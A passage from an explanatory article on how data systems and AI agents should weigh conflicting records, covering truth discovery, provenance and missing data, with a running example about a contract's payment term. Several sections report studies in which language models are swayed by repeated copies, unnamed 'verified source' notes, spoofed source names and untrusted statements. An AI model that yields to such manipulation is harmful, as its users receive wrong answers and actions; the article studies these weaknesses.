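| Flights | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

Some of this lead comes from recognising equivalent times, which has little to do with judging sources. The flight sites write the same time in different ways, with or without a date or time zone. A language model can recognise that these are the same, while the older algorithms compare the text more literally. Kucuk and colleagues also didn't test a method that detects copying, although such methods helped most on flights in the earlier studies.

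The lead did not extend to every model. With the prompts that worked best for GPT-4o-mini, the larger GPT-4o scored 0.81 on flights and 0.74 on movies, both below LTM. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.80 on books, the best of the three models, but only 0.34 on flights. Its precision on flights was 77% and its recall 22%, which suggests it mostly left answers out rather than getting them wrong. The researchers limited every reply to 256 tokens, so the model may have run out of space.

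Familiar source names could explain part of the result. An example in the flight prompts includes values from both "aa", the code for American Airlines, and the tracking site FlightAware. The original flight study took its truth labels from the airlines' own websites. A model that recognised "aa" and always chose its value could therefore match the labels for that airline's flights without comparing the sources. GPT-4o-mini probably didn't do this consistently, because it scored only 0.84 on actual departure times.

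Other evidence suggests that recognising a reliable source is not enough, because models may not give it more weight. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.41 between models' ratings of sources and independent reliability ratings. However, how much the models changed their beliefs after reading a claim had a correlation of only 0.09 with the source's actual reliability.

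The models may also have seen the answers during training, since the flight, book and movie data are all public. Kucuk and colleagues tested this for flights by replacing identifiers such as "AA-1007-MIA-PHX" with labels such as "FLIGHT-001". The best score fell only from 0.912 to 0.905, and 15 of the 16 prompts still beat every older algorithm, so the model was probably not mainly recalling timetables. But the test left the source names in place, so it cannot rule out the first explanation. Replacing the source names, or swapping them between sources, would test that explanation directly.

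For books, the prompts included real ISBNs, and the model seems to have used outside knowledge. Telling it to use only values from the listed sources lowered the F1 score in all four comparisons. This suggests that it had been adding or correcting authors' names, although it may only have been tidying their format. The model would have no outside knowledge of a supplier's private payment terms, so its results on books may not carry over to them.

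### When the majority is wrong

Truth discovery can overrule a majority only if other data show that the majority is less reliable. Li, Dong and colleagues examined 20 of AccuCopy's errors on flight data. Accurate information about reliability and copying would have fixed 12. In seven of the other eight, more than half of the sites gave the wrong value, and at most three other sites agreed with the airline.

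Waguih and Berti-Équille simulated a harsher case in which 80% of the sources were always wrong. When the sources gave only a few values for each item, most algorithms were right 10% to 40% of the time, which was worse than guessing. The algorithms generally did better with more values, because the wrong sources then agreed with each other less often.

This can also happen when the sources are AI agents. Berti-Equille asked 13 agents 160 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Six of the agents used the model Llama 3.2 and were right 43% to 49% of the time. Four used versions of Qwen2.5 and were right 76% to 83% of the time.

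A majority vote was right on 62.4% of the questions, but the Dawid-Skene method was right on only 50.0%. The Llama agents agreed with each other so often that Dawid-Skene ranked them as the most reliable. The same method beat majority voting on simulated agents that made errors independently, so the shared errors caused its poor result on the real agents. Giving each family of models about one vote in total raised accuracy on the real agents to 71.6%.

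That correction can also do harm. Berti-Equille repeated the test with thousands of smaller groups of agents. On MMLU, the correction beat majority voting in 98% of randomly chosen groups where the largest family was not the most accurate, but lost in 84% of those where it was. Extra votes for a strong source crudely give it more weight, and the correction removes them. Berti-Equille tried two ways of telling these cases apart without labelled answers, and neither worked.

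In the running example, discounting the copies is correct, but the answer still depends on the assumed accuracies. If the three systems were right more than about 87% of the time instead of 70%, their 1.24 votes would outweigh the contract's one vote, and the answer would again be 30.

### Too little evidence about a source

A program needs many overlapping values to estimate reliability well. Even if all four of the contract's values were right, that would be weak evidence of its accuracy, because a source with an accuracy of 0.7 would get all four right 24% of the time. Li, Gao and colleagues note that sources with only one or two values are common, and describe a method that calculates a confidence interval for each source's reliability instead of a single number.

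An agent in the middle of a task has even less information for judging sources. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) points out that truth discovery analyzes a whole collection of claims, while agents that share a memory need an immediate decision about each new entry. A company could run the calculation in advance and store an accuracy for each source for the agent to look up.

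When the data don't settle which sources are reliable, the starting values can determine the result. Waguih and Berti-Équille found that changing the starting value generally made no difference, but they always gave every source the same value. Li, Gao and colleagues explain that equal starting values make the result depend on the majority.

An example in their survey shows how little equal starting values can achieve. Three sources list the birthplaces of six politicians. Sources 2 and 3 agree on three of the politicians. Source 1 agrees with Source 2 that George Washington was born in Virginia, and with Source 3 that Barack Obama was born in Kenya. Counting the sources equally would give Virginia for Washington and Kenya for Obama. Truth discovery also chooses Virginia for Washington, but it chooses Source 2's answer, Hawaii, for Obama.

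Both answers are correct, but the program cannot work them out from the pattern of agreement alone. Sources 2 and 3 are in the same position, so any reason to prefer Hawaii to Kenya is also a reason to prefer Source 3's Maryland to Virginia. Unless the program breaks the tie at random, it needs outside information, such as one birthplace that someone has already checked.

Some algorithms are unstable for other reasons. LTM starts from random guesses, and Waguih and Berti-Équille needed more than 100 runs to get a steady average. AccuCopy may never converge, because a change in the values it marks as true can reverse its estimate of which source copied the other, which can then change the values again. Dong and colleagues stop the program when they detect this cycle.

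### Reliability that varies by field

A single accuracy score for each source hides differences between fields. Li, Dong and colleagues found that FlightAware often gave wrong scheduled arrival times. For one flight, it had the right scheduled departure time but an impossible arrival time. Bloomberg matched the stock labels only 83% of the time, possibly because it defines some financial ratios differently from other sites.

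Estimating accuracy separately for each field can help, but it leaves less data for each estimate. In the one-day test, it raised one version of ACCU from 0.913 to 0.929 on stocks but lowered it from 0.844 to 0.833 on flights. Over the whole month, it raised the average on flights from 0.866 to 0.956. For the payment term, the agent needs the database's accuracy on payment terms, because a high overall score could come from correct names and telephone numbers. ACCU assumes that true values don't change over time, so a source that was right last year may look inaccurate today.

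### Checking a few values by hand

A few verified answers can improve accuracy more than a better algorithm. In Berti-Equille's test on MMLU, using 20 labelled questions to pick the best single agent gave 80.5% accuracy, compared with 71.1% for the best-known grouping by model family. Labels can also partly make up for missing source names. Without the names, the program that Heidari and colleagues trained on labelled examples still had an average precision of about 94%, down from 98%.

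The finance team could similarly ask 20 customers which payment term they agreed to. If the database were right for 14 of them, its estimated accuracy on this field would be 0.7, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.48 to 0.85. The whole interval is below 0.87, the accuracy at which the database and its copies would outweigh the contract, so if the contract's accuracy is 0.95, the agent would have good reason to prefer 60 days.

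## What a record's origin shows, and how models respond to it

Checking 20 customers would show how often the database is wrong about payment terms, but not whether this 30 is wrong. To find that out, the agent could trace where the 30 came from. People use "provenance" to mean three different things, and only one of them answers that question.

### Lineage, authority and reputation

A value's *lineage* is the series of steps that brought it from an observation or agreement into the record. If a clerk typed the payment term into the database and a nightly program copied it to the help desk, those steps are the lineage of the help-desk value. Two fields in the same row can have different lineages.

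*Authority* is a source's standing to settle what a field's value is, and it can change without any change to the data. If the database has a wrong value of 30 for payment terms, the company doesn't correct it by naming the database its system of record for that field.

*Reputation* is what people expect of a source, given its past accuracy or just its name. The accuracies of 0.95 and 0.7 in the truth discovery example are reputations expressed as numbers. They describe a source in general, and a source that is right 95% of the time is still wrong about some customers.

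Scholars of hadith, the reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did, examine the chain of people who passed on a report and separately grade each person's reliability. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) proposes grading AI agents in the same way. A chain is only as trustworthy as its least reliable member, unless independent chains support the same claim. By that rule, a program that copies a database perfectly every night cannot make up for a careless clerk at the start of the chain.

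### Tracing the 30 to a typing error

*Why and Where*, a paper by Buneman, Khanna and Tan, introduced two kinds of provenance for a value that a database query returns. *Where-provenance* identifies the cells the query copied the value from. *Why-provenance* identifies each set of input records that was enough to put the value's row in the result.

Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, use a travel website to explain the provenance of a query result. One table lists travel agencies and their phone numbers, and another lists tours. A query asks for the name and phone number of every agency that offers boat tours. BayTours offers two, one to Santa Cruz and one to Monterey, so its row in the result has two "witnesses", or sets of records that are each enough to produce it. Each witness consists of the agency's row and one of the boat tours. But the phone number in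 the result comes from a single cell in the agencies table.

The same difference matters for the payment term. If the reporting system lists every customer with an unpaid invoice, and this customer has twelve, their row has twelve witnesses, one for each invoice. But the 30 in that row comes from one database cell, so an agent that counted witnesses would mistake one typed number for twelve pieces of evidence.

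Where- and why-provenance describe what queries do, so they cannot explain a value that someone typed by hand. The World Wide Web Consortium's provenance standard, PROV, also covers manual steps. Its data model, *PROV-DM*, describes a history in terms of entities (such as documents and records), activities that use or produce them, and agents that bear responsibility. An agent in PROV can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software, so the term is broader than "AI agent".

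| Activity | Entity used | Entity produced | Agent responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | Draft contract, 60 days | Signed contract, 60 days | Supplier and customer |
| Data entry | Signed contract, 60 days | Database row, 30 days | Clerk |
| Nightly copying | Database row, 30 days | Help-desk record, 30 days | Copying program |
| Nightly copying | Database row, 30 days | Reporting record, 30 days | Copying program |

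Both copies came from the database row, and the row came from the contract. The value changed during data entry, when the clerk read 60 and typed 30.

PROV does not label this step as an error. If the customer had agreed to a shorter term and the clerk had entered it correctly, the table would look the same unless someone had also recorded the new agreement. The agent still needs to look for an amendment, but the provenance record shows which step to ask about and who carried it out.

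A record's history often has gaps. *Data Provenance*, a set of lecture slides by Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001), notes that provenance is typically lost when people copy or transform databases. An agent's own activity log doesn't fill these gaps. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), distinguishes what influenced an agent's output from what supports it. A log showing that the agent read 30 in the database explains why it answered 30, but it isn't evidence that 30 is correct.

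### What lineage adds to copy detection

Truth-discovery methods have to infer copying from shared mistakes. Recorded lineage shows directly which system copied which, even when the original is accurate.

Lineage can also reveal copying that passes through several sources. *LaunderBench* (2026), a test for research agents, gives the example of an agent reporting that a place called Veramoor was founded in 1204 and that many sources confirm it. Every page gives 1204, but the citations all lead back to one anonymous forum post whose author admits to guessing. In one version of the test, the pages form two chains that seem independent but end at the same post.

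*Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) turns this into a rule. It traces each record back to its roots, the sources with no recorded origin of their own. Two records count as independent only if each has at least one acceptable root and they share no roots. The help-desk and reporting systems fail this test because both got their values from the database.

With the full history, the database also fails the test, because the clerk copied its payment term from the contract. Its 30 days is a miscopy of the contract's 60, so it should not count as separate evidence. The earlier calculation, which treated it as certain that the two systems had copied the database, gave 60 days a probability of about 0.85. Excluding the database as well leaves only the contract, and the probability rises to 0.95, the contract's assumed accuracy.

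The rule is deliberately cautious about missing histories. If nobody knows where the database's 30 came from, it has no acceptable root and cannot be used to confirm or outvote other values. This could discard good evidence, since the clerk might have phoned the customer to check.

Records with different roots aren't necessarily independent, since two employees could each accept the same wrong default. *GraphEcho* (2026), which tests whether repeating the same evidence changes an agent's decision, similarly notes that two studies can have different document identifiers without being statistically independent.

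### When origin is good evidence, and when it misleads

Origin is strongest as evidence when the source creates the fact. The contract the two companies signed sets the payment term rather than reporting a term set elsewhere. Direct observation is also strong evidence, as when an airline records its own departures. In both cases, few steps separate the fact from the record, which leaves few chances for error. If each copying step preserves a value 99% of the time, ten steps preserve it about 90% of the time.

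Even a signed contract can mislead. A later amendment may have replaced the payment term. The contract may also misstate what the parties agreed, an error that courts can sometimes correct. It could be a forgery, which is hard to detect when an agent sees only a scanned image of the signature. And even if the contract is authoritative for the payment term, that authority doesn't extend to other fields, such as the customer's phone number.

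Official records can also be wrong. In February 2009, Companies House, the register of British companies, recorded that Taylor & Sons Ltd, an engineering firm in Cardiff, was in liquidation. The court order behind the entry was for a different company, Taylor & Son Ltd. Companies House corrected the register within days, but credit reference agencies had already received the false entry, and the firm went into administration about two months later. In *Sebry v Companies House* (2015), the High Court ruled that the mistake had caused the firm's collapse and that Companies House was liable.

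Checking the source's authority would not have revealed this mistake, because the register was the official source. Checking the entry's lineage would have, because the court order named the other company. Checking more sources could have made things worse if they were credit agencies repeating the register. An agent should therefore normally start with the authoritative source, but also check how that source got the value when the stakes are high or another record disagrees.

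### Which sources models prefer

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested whether language models give more weight to some kinds of source than others. The study used 13 open-weight models and 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables about fictional people, places and organisations. The tables in each pair differed in one value, such as a person's date of birth, and both values were plausible. The sources were also fictional, so the models had no information about their track records.

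The models had to choose between the two values, A and B. Schuster and colleagues first measured the probability of A without any sources, then attached a source to each table and measured it again:

**source preference = P(A with sources) − P(A without sources)**

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 50%, and this rises to 60% when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media account. The preference for the agency is then 10 percentage points. Subtracting the original probability removes any preference the model already had for A. The researchers also showed every pair in both orders, because models sometimes favour whichever answer comes first.

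All 13 models preferred a value with a named source to one marked as having no source. In their combined ranking, government came first, newspapers second, and individuals last, whether named people or social media accounts. Eleven models ranked both government and newspapers above both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

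This may be partly sensible, because the researchers matched each agency to its subject, such as a civil registry for facts about a person, and a real registry would have authority over a date of birth. But the models had only the sources' names to go on, not how any source had obtained its value.

### When repetition beats the source

Repeating the less trusted value was enough to reverse these preferences. Schuster and colleagues put one government table against a value from social media and presented the social media side in three ways:

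| Social media side | Average change in preference | Side the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own table | 33.9 points | Social media |
| One account, with the same table shown twice | 30.0 points | Social media |
| Two accounts, both named above a single table | 6.2 points | Government |

Adding a second account had little effect unless the table itself appeared again. Showing the models one account's table twice had almost as much effect as adding a real second source. This is a problem in the running example, where an agent that searches all four systems reads 30 three times and 60 once. Telling the models to assess each source and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original ranking.

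Schuster and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, to ignore repetition. They kept an unchanged copy of the model as a "teacher" and trained a "student" to match the teacher's answers. The student saw some prompts with a repeated table, but its target was always the teacher's answer to the version without repetition. The training minimised this loss:

**0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)**

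D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The first term preserves the model's existing preferences among sources, and the second penalises the model for changing its answer when a table appears twice. The last 200 training steps used only the first term.

The training examples used newspapers and named people, while the tests used government agencies and social media accounts. When a government value competed with a repeated value that had no source, the fine-tuned model, prompted to consider credibility, shifted by 9.55 points instead of 45.9, a 79.2% reduction. Its preference for government over no source fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points, 72.5% of the original.

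This result is promising, but it comes from one small model choosing between two answers without reasoning first. The training also preserves the model's existing preferences, including any bad ones. The training examples contained repeated tables but no independent confirmations, so the model got no practice in telling the two apart.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) gave models false news reports about invented people and asked whether the claims were true, false or uncertain. Phi-4, a small open model, accepted 33% of the claims after one report and 96% after three identical copies. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 11% after one report, 59% after three identical copies and 100% after three differently worded reports. Some larger models can use a written explanation of copying.

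The researchers then added a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story. The two small models they ran locally ignored the note, but Gemini 2.5 Pro took it into account. This shows that Gemini could use information about the reports' origin when someone provided it, but not that it could have discovered the copying itself.

### Changing only the source label

In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested open-weight models on 450 tasks in which an agent had to choose its next action rather than answer a question. Each prompt included a policy that let current user requests, trusted records and explicit policies determine the action, but not outside notes or outdated records.

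The researchers changed each prompt only by adding one statement, labelled as coming from either a trusted, current source or an untrusted, external one. Some statements supported the correct action, and others supported a different one, such as a cancellation when the customer wanted an exchange.

Changing the statement's label changed the model's choice in 5.4% of cases when the statement competed with the correct action, and in 1.7% when it supported the correct action. For competing statements, changing the label from trusted to untrusted corrected a wrong choice in 4.0% of cases and made a correct choice wrong in 1.2%, so the models were generally right to respond to the label.

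The models did not discount untrusted statements completely. Liao and colleagues also measured support for the correct action by summing the log-odds the model gave each part of it. A competing statement reduced this support by 2.079 when labeled trusted and by 1.098 when labeled untrusted. The policy ruled out untrusted statements, so ideally the second figure would have been close to zero.

Actual errors followed the same pattern. The five models chose wrongly 6.7% of the time before the researchers added a competing statement, 9.5% when the statement came from an untrusted source and 12.2% when it came from a trusted one. The last figure is harder to judge, because a contradiction from a trusted source might be a good reason to reconsider.

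The 2.4% figure comes from a different test, which removed evidence instead of adding it. In one task, the user had authorised two checked bags, but an outdated preference was for four. Qwen3-4B correctly chose two when it had all the information. It chose four when the authorisation was removed, and two again when the outdated preference was removed as well. Across four models, 2.4% of comparisons followed this pattern of correct, wrong and correct again. In these cases, the valid evidence had been hiding the influence of information the agent should not have used.

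Liao and colleagues built the tasks to include misleading information, so the rates don't show how often agents fail in ordinary use. The effects also varied widely by model. Changing the label on a competing statement altered 0.8% of choices for Qwen3-4B and 15.0% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

The policy reduced errors with untrusted competitors from 14.9% to 9.5%, but it also reduced errors with trusted competitors, from 15.9% to 12.2%. This suggests that the policy made the models better at the task in general, as well as more careful about untrusted sources.

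### Knowing the better source but using the worse one

In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) examined whether models act on their own judgements of sources. They generated documents about fictional subjects in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction and anonymous rants, and labelled each with either a matching web address or "unknown". The prompts told the models to ignore untrustworthy sources. The table shows the range of error rates across sources and pairs of sources.

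| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer when the only relevant source is untrustworthy | 99–100% | 37–71% | 99–100% |
| Answer from the more reliable of two conflicting sources | 10–34% | 3–29% | 1–28% |
| Write a summary without using the less reliable source | 20–79% | 5–67% | 41–87% |

The models did much better when a more reliable source was available. For all but one pair of sources, OpenAI's o3 made errors in at most 8% of conflicts, but it almost never declined to answer when its only source was unreliable. In the running example, an agent like this might prefer the contract if it found it, but confidently report 30 if its search returned only the database.

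When asked directly, all the models could identify the more reliable sources. Ahdritz and Kleiman found a similar gap between recognizing reliable sources and relying on them when they inserted conflicting details into real news articles from Reuters and from unreliable websites. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to give the Reuters answer 24% of the time, usually answering "I don't know" instead. When asked to explain, it typically said that Reuters was more trustworthy but still declined to choose.

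These models date from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones also let source names outweigh better information. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, as agents that searched the web for products, hotels and research papers. The researchers looked at pairs of results where the agent chose only one and the better result met one more of the user's requirements. When the worse result came from a website the model preferred and the better one from a website it tended to avoid, the typical model chose the worse result 68% of the time. When the better result came from the preferred website and the worse one from the avoided website, it chose the worse result 2% of the time.

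Song and colleagues then swapped the displayed websites while keeping the titles and descriptions the same. Every model chose the same item more often when it appeared to come from a preferred website. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the increase was 27 percentage points for products, 20 for hotels and 14 for papers.

### Evidence of origin or the look of authority

A preference for certain sources can still be reasonable if it tracks expertise. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) reports some evidence that models' preferences do. Models in the study chose between equivalent papers labelled with different journals or conferences. They chose the paper labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the subject was health, but only 19% when it was computer vision.

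The same study also found preferences that had little to do with expertise. Some models judged a news outlet differently when its age was given in years instead of as a founding date. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when it was identified by name, but only 53% of the time when it was identified by its X handle. Khan and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit this reliance on names by imitating a trusted source.

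A claim of authority can persuade a model even when the source is unnamed. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions, then added a note that "the verified source" gave a particular wrong answer. The note did not identify the source or its verifier, but it changed 45% to 88% of the correct answers in seven of the models. The eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, showed no increase in wrong answers.

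In all five open-weight models, the note changed the fewest answers when it was worded as a tentative suggestion and the most when it was attributed to a "verified source", although the evidence was equally weak. In most models, the note also had more effect than a user who claimed to be an expert and gave the same wrong answer.

*LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that six models tended to favour a user's information over a database's, even when the user was wrong. This may not conflict with Kumar and Chopra's finding, because they tested each kind of claim separately against the model's own answer, while Li, Guo and colleagues had the user and the database contradict each other.

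Models also give weight to signs of careful research without checking them. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed six models a workplace discussion in which four sources gave different estimates of a figure, such as customer retention. One source described a plausible method, and in some versions it also gave statistics that were impossible for its sample size, such as a margin of error about 50 times too small for a survey of 2,400 customers.

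Adding valid statistics to a source made the models move further towards its estimate, and adding impossible statistics had about 74% as much effect. Yet the models identified the specific flaw in the retention claim at least 95% of the time when researchers showed them that claim alone and asked for a statistical review. They found the flaw in a marketing claim much less often, so lack of knowledge may explain some of the other failures.

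Warnings to the models had mixed results. A checklist of the exact statistical errors to look for made GPT-5.4 rely less on impossible statistics, with little change in how much it relied on valid ones. The same checklist made Claude Sonnet 4.5 rely much less on both, and Qwen 32B rely more on both. The models gave almost no weight to methods described in technical jargon from the wrong field.

These experiments suggest that models respond more to the appearance of authority than to evidence of origin. Their answers change when a name, a label or the word "verified" changes, even if nothing else does. They can also use real information about origin, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did when told that several reports were copies. The researchers wrote the labels and notes, so the models never had to check whether a claim about a source was true.

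A more direct test would give a model two conflicting records, one with a documented history and no special label, and the other with a "verified" label and no history. The running example could become such a test if the nightly program marked every database row as "verified". The label would be no evidence that the clerk had typed the right number, but many models would probably become more likely to answer 30.

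## What completeness does and does not show

A complete record can still contain wrong values, so the database's ten filled fields are not in themselves a reason to prefer its 30 days to the contract's 60.

Completeness is more useful for interpreting omissions. An omission suggests that the missing value is false if the source usually lists every true value, but it shows almost nothing if the source lists very few of them.

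### When an omission is evidence

Omissions matter most for fields with several true values, such as the cast of a film. *A Bayesian Approach to Discovering Truth from Conflicting Sources for Data Integration* (Zhao, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2012) uses an invented example in which three websites list actors in a Harry Potter film, and at least one wrongly includes Johnny Depp.

| Source | Actors listed | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
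|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Radcliffe, Watson, Grint | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Netflix | Radcliffe | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| BadSource.com | Radcliffe, Watson, Depp | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Precision is the share of listed actors who were in the film, and recall is the share of the film's actors that the site lists. Accuracy counts each omission as a claim that the actor was not in the film, so Netflix and BadSource.com have the same accuracy even though Netflix has no false entries and BadSource.com has one. Voting can't distinguish Grint from Depp either, because each appears on only one site. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed LTM, one of the truth discovery methods described earlier, to estimate separately how often a source omits true values and how often it lists false ones.

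*Fusing Data with Correlations* (Pochampally, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2015) gives a formula for the weight of an omission. It uses a source's recall, r, and its false positive rate, q, the probability that the source lists a given false value. Listing a value multiplies the odds that it is true by r/q, and omitting it multiplies them by (1−r)/(1−q).

Suppose an agent needs a list of the customer's delivery sites, and there is a 50% chance that a site in Leeds is one of them. The database has a recall of 0.9. The contract has a recall of 0.3, because it lists only the sites in use when the parties signed. Both have a false positive rate of 0.1. If the database omits Leeds, the odds that it is a delivery site are multiplied by 0.1/0.9 = 0.11, and the probability falls from 50% to 10%. If the contract omits Leeds, the odds are multiplied by 0.7/0.9 = 0.78, and the probability falls only to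 44%.

The formula also gives more weight to a site's being listed in the database (r/q = 9) than in the contract (r/q = 3), because the database is more precise. With equal false positive rates, and true and false candidates equally common, 90% of the sites in the database are real, compared with 75% of those in the contract. In the last row of the table, the contract has the same precision as the database.

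| Source | Recall | Precision | False positive rate | Factor if listed | Factor if omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.11 |
| Contract, same false positive rate | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.78 |
| Contract, same precision | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.033 | 9 | 0.72 |

This holds in general. Pochampally and colleagues calculate the false positive rate, q, from precision, p, recall, r, and the prior probability that a value is true, α, using the formula q = α/(1−α) × (1−p)/p × r. Dividing r by q cancels the recall and leaves (1−α)/α × p/(1−p), so for a given precision, recall changes only the weight of an omission.

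Sources that omit a claim can outweigh sources that agree on it. In another of their examples, five programs extract facts from Barack Obama's Wikipedia page, and two of them report that he died in 1982 because they misread a sentence about his father. One of the two is slightly better than chance and the other slightly worse, so their factors of 1.33 and 0.75 cancel out. The other three omit the claim, and their factors of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5 reduce its probability from 50% to 9%.

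An omission counts as evidence only if the source covers the subject. Hulu, a fourth site in the film example, lists no cast for the Harry Potter film, so Zhao and colleagues draw no conclusion from Grint's absence there. Omissions also count for less when sources divide up the work, as when one program reads the text of a page and another reads only its summary box. If the help-desk system copies its list of sites from the database, a site missing from both counts as a single omission.

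Judging each value separately can lead to accepting too many false ones. *Discovering Multiple Truths with a Hybrid Model* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of three sources that list ice hockey equipment. Two sources list a helmet, two list a stick, and one each lists boots and skis, which the example counts as wrong. The table shows the probability that each value is true.

| Method | Helmet or stick (each) | Boots or skis (each) |
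|---|---|---|
| ACCU, which assumes one true value | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Precision and recall, each value judged separately | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| HYBRID | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The precision-and-recall method accepts any value with a probability above 0.5, so it accepts all four. HYBRID chooses true values one at a time, and at each step it also considers the possibility that there are no more. The values therefore compete, as they do in ACCU, but HYBRID can accept more than one. On author lists for 100 books, HYBRID had an F1 of 0.957 and the precision-and-recall method 0.947. ACCU had 0.692, because it returned only one author per book.

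The payment term has one true value, and each source gives at most one. Zhao and colleagues point out that in such cases a source that misses the true value gives a false one instead, so the two kinds of error are the same. Recall therefore doesn't help an agent choose between 60 and 30.

### Absence and a recorded "no"

Recall does matter when the agent searches for an amendment to the contract and finds none. Suppose 20% of such contracts have an amendment, and the archive holds 90% of all amendments. An empty search then lowers the probability of an amendment to about 2%. If the archive holds only 30% of them, the probability is still about 15%. A note in the archive stating that the parties made no amendment would be a different kind of evidence, because someone would have recorded the answer directly.

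Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *PatientFlowSynth*, test whether medical agents can tell these situations apart. The benchmark has 18,000 tasks based on the charts of 225 synthetic patients. Some tasks ask whether a patient received a vaccine at a particular visit:

| What the chart contains for that visit | Correct label |
|---|---|
| A vaccination marked "completed" | Supported |
| A vaccination marked "not-done" | Refuted |
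| No qualifying record | Insufficient evidence |
| Both a "completed" and a "not-done" record | Conflicting evidence |

A record can also exist without answering the question. In one task, the chart contains a haemoglobin test that is marked "final" but has no result, so the correct label is "insufficient evidence". A test marked "entered in error" also doesn't count as a negative result. An agent gets full credit for reporting that evidence is missing only if it also ran a complete search, in which one response contains every match for the right patient, date and visit.

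In the main experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna did 3,600 tasks twice, once with a hint that the charts mark a completed visit as "finished". The hint raised its rate of full success from 40.7% to 51.3%. But in the 900 tasks where evidence for the main claim was missing, the hint lowered its rate of correct labels from 49.2% to 29.3%.

The reason seems to be that Luna had often been right by accident. Without the hint, it found the visit in 661 of the 900 tasks, and when its search failed, it could answer "insufficient evidence" whatever the chart contained. With the hint, it found the visit every time and had to interpret the records. Of the 226 labels that went from right to wrong, 170 were in tasks where Luna found the visit only with the hint. In 169 of the 226, it now labelled the claim "supported". In tasks where it found the visit both times, its accuracy hardly changed.

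Explicit rules helped much more. Cuturrufo and colleagues also edited the anonymised records of 74 real hospital patients to create the same four situations. When GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra were given only the search and citation requirements, they correctly labelled 1 of 296 cases with missing evidence. With a full list of which statuses support or refute a claim, they labelled all 296 correctly. Some of the earlier errors may reflect the benchmark's conventions, which the models had not been given. However, two clinical reviewers, working independently after seeing definitions and examples, gave the expected label in all nine missing-evidence cases they reviewed.

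### Why values are missing

What a blank shows also depends on how it came about. Statisticians distinguish three mechanisms:

- **Missing completely at random:** the chance of a blank has nothing to do with any value, recorded or not. A fault that erases entries at random would have this effect.
- **Missing at random:** the chance of a blank depends only on values that the data do contain. For example, older accounts may have more blanks, and the database shows when each account opened.
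- **Missing not at random:** the chance of a blank depends on the missing value itself, even after allowing for the recorded ones. For example, clerks may skip the payment term when it is unusual.

The last mechanism can mislead an agent badly. Suppose 700 of a supplier's customers have 30 days to pay and 300 have 60. Clerks fill in the term for 95% of the first group but only 40% of the second. Although 30% of the customers have 60-day terms, those terms make up only 15% of the filled fields and would make up 84% of the blank ones. A program that filled every blank with the most common value, 30, would make the database complete but get 84% of the new entries wrong.

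Shi, Hubbard and colleagues (2024) note that research on health records largely treats missing values as random, although the causes often depend on the patients. The cause may not be clear from the records. In *From Manual Search to Artificial Intelligence*, a study of patients' paths through care, 29.7% of diagnosed patients had no recorded prescription for their condition. Some may have gone untreated and others may have had treatment that nobody recorded, but the researchers could not tell which without outside prescribing data. A blank field can also be correct, such as the date of death for a living person.

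Health records offer good evidence that a record's completeness can depend on what it describes. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care at three New York hospitals. To avoid relying entirely on the electronic record to measure health, the study used the anaesthetist's rating, which also draws on examining the patient. The rating ran from 1, for a healthy patient, to 4, for one with a severe disease that constantly threatened life.

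They then counted the days in the previous year on which each patient had a laboratory result or a medication order. The sickest group averaged 9.4 days with laboratory results, compared with 2.9 for the healthiest. After adjustment for age, sex, diagnosis, procedure and type of admission, the sickest patients had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results and 6.85 times as many with medication orders.

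A researcher who keeps only patients with plenty of data will therefore study people who are sicker than average. The study did not check whether the values were correct, so it doesn't show whether fuller records are any more or less accurate. It also measured how often a record gained new data. *Digital Health Data Quality Issues*, a systematic review, calls this density and distinguishes it from having all the desired kinds of data. Customer records may follow a similar pattern, with the most data on customers who complain or pay late, because staff deal with them more often.

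### Measuring completeness and correctness separately

*Data from national health registers as endpoints for the Tromsø Study* (Varmdal, Løchen and colleagues, 2021) compares Norway's Stroke Register and Patient Register with a list of 198 strokes among 23,665 people, which experts had confirmed from medical records. Doctors and nurses enter cases in the Stroke Register by hand, while the Patient Register takes its data automatically from hospitals' administrative systems. The last two columns of the table show the results of applying Pochampally and colleagues' formulas to the study's counts.

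| Source | Share of true strokes included | Share of entries that were true strokes | Factor if listed | Factor if omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
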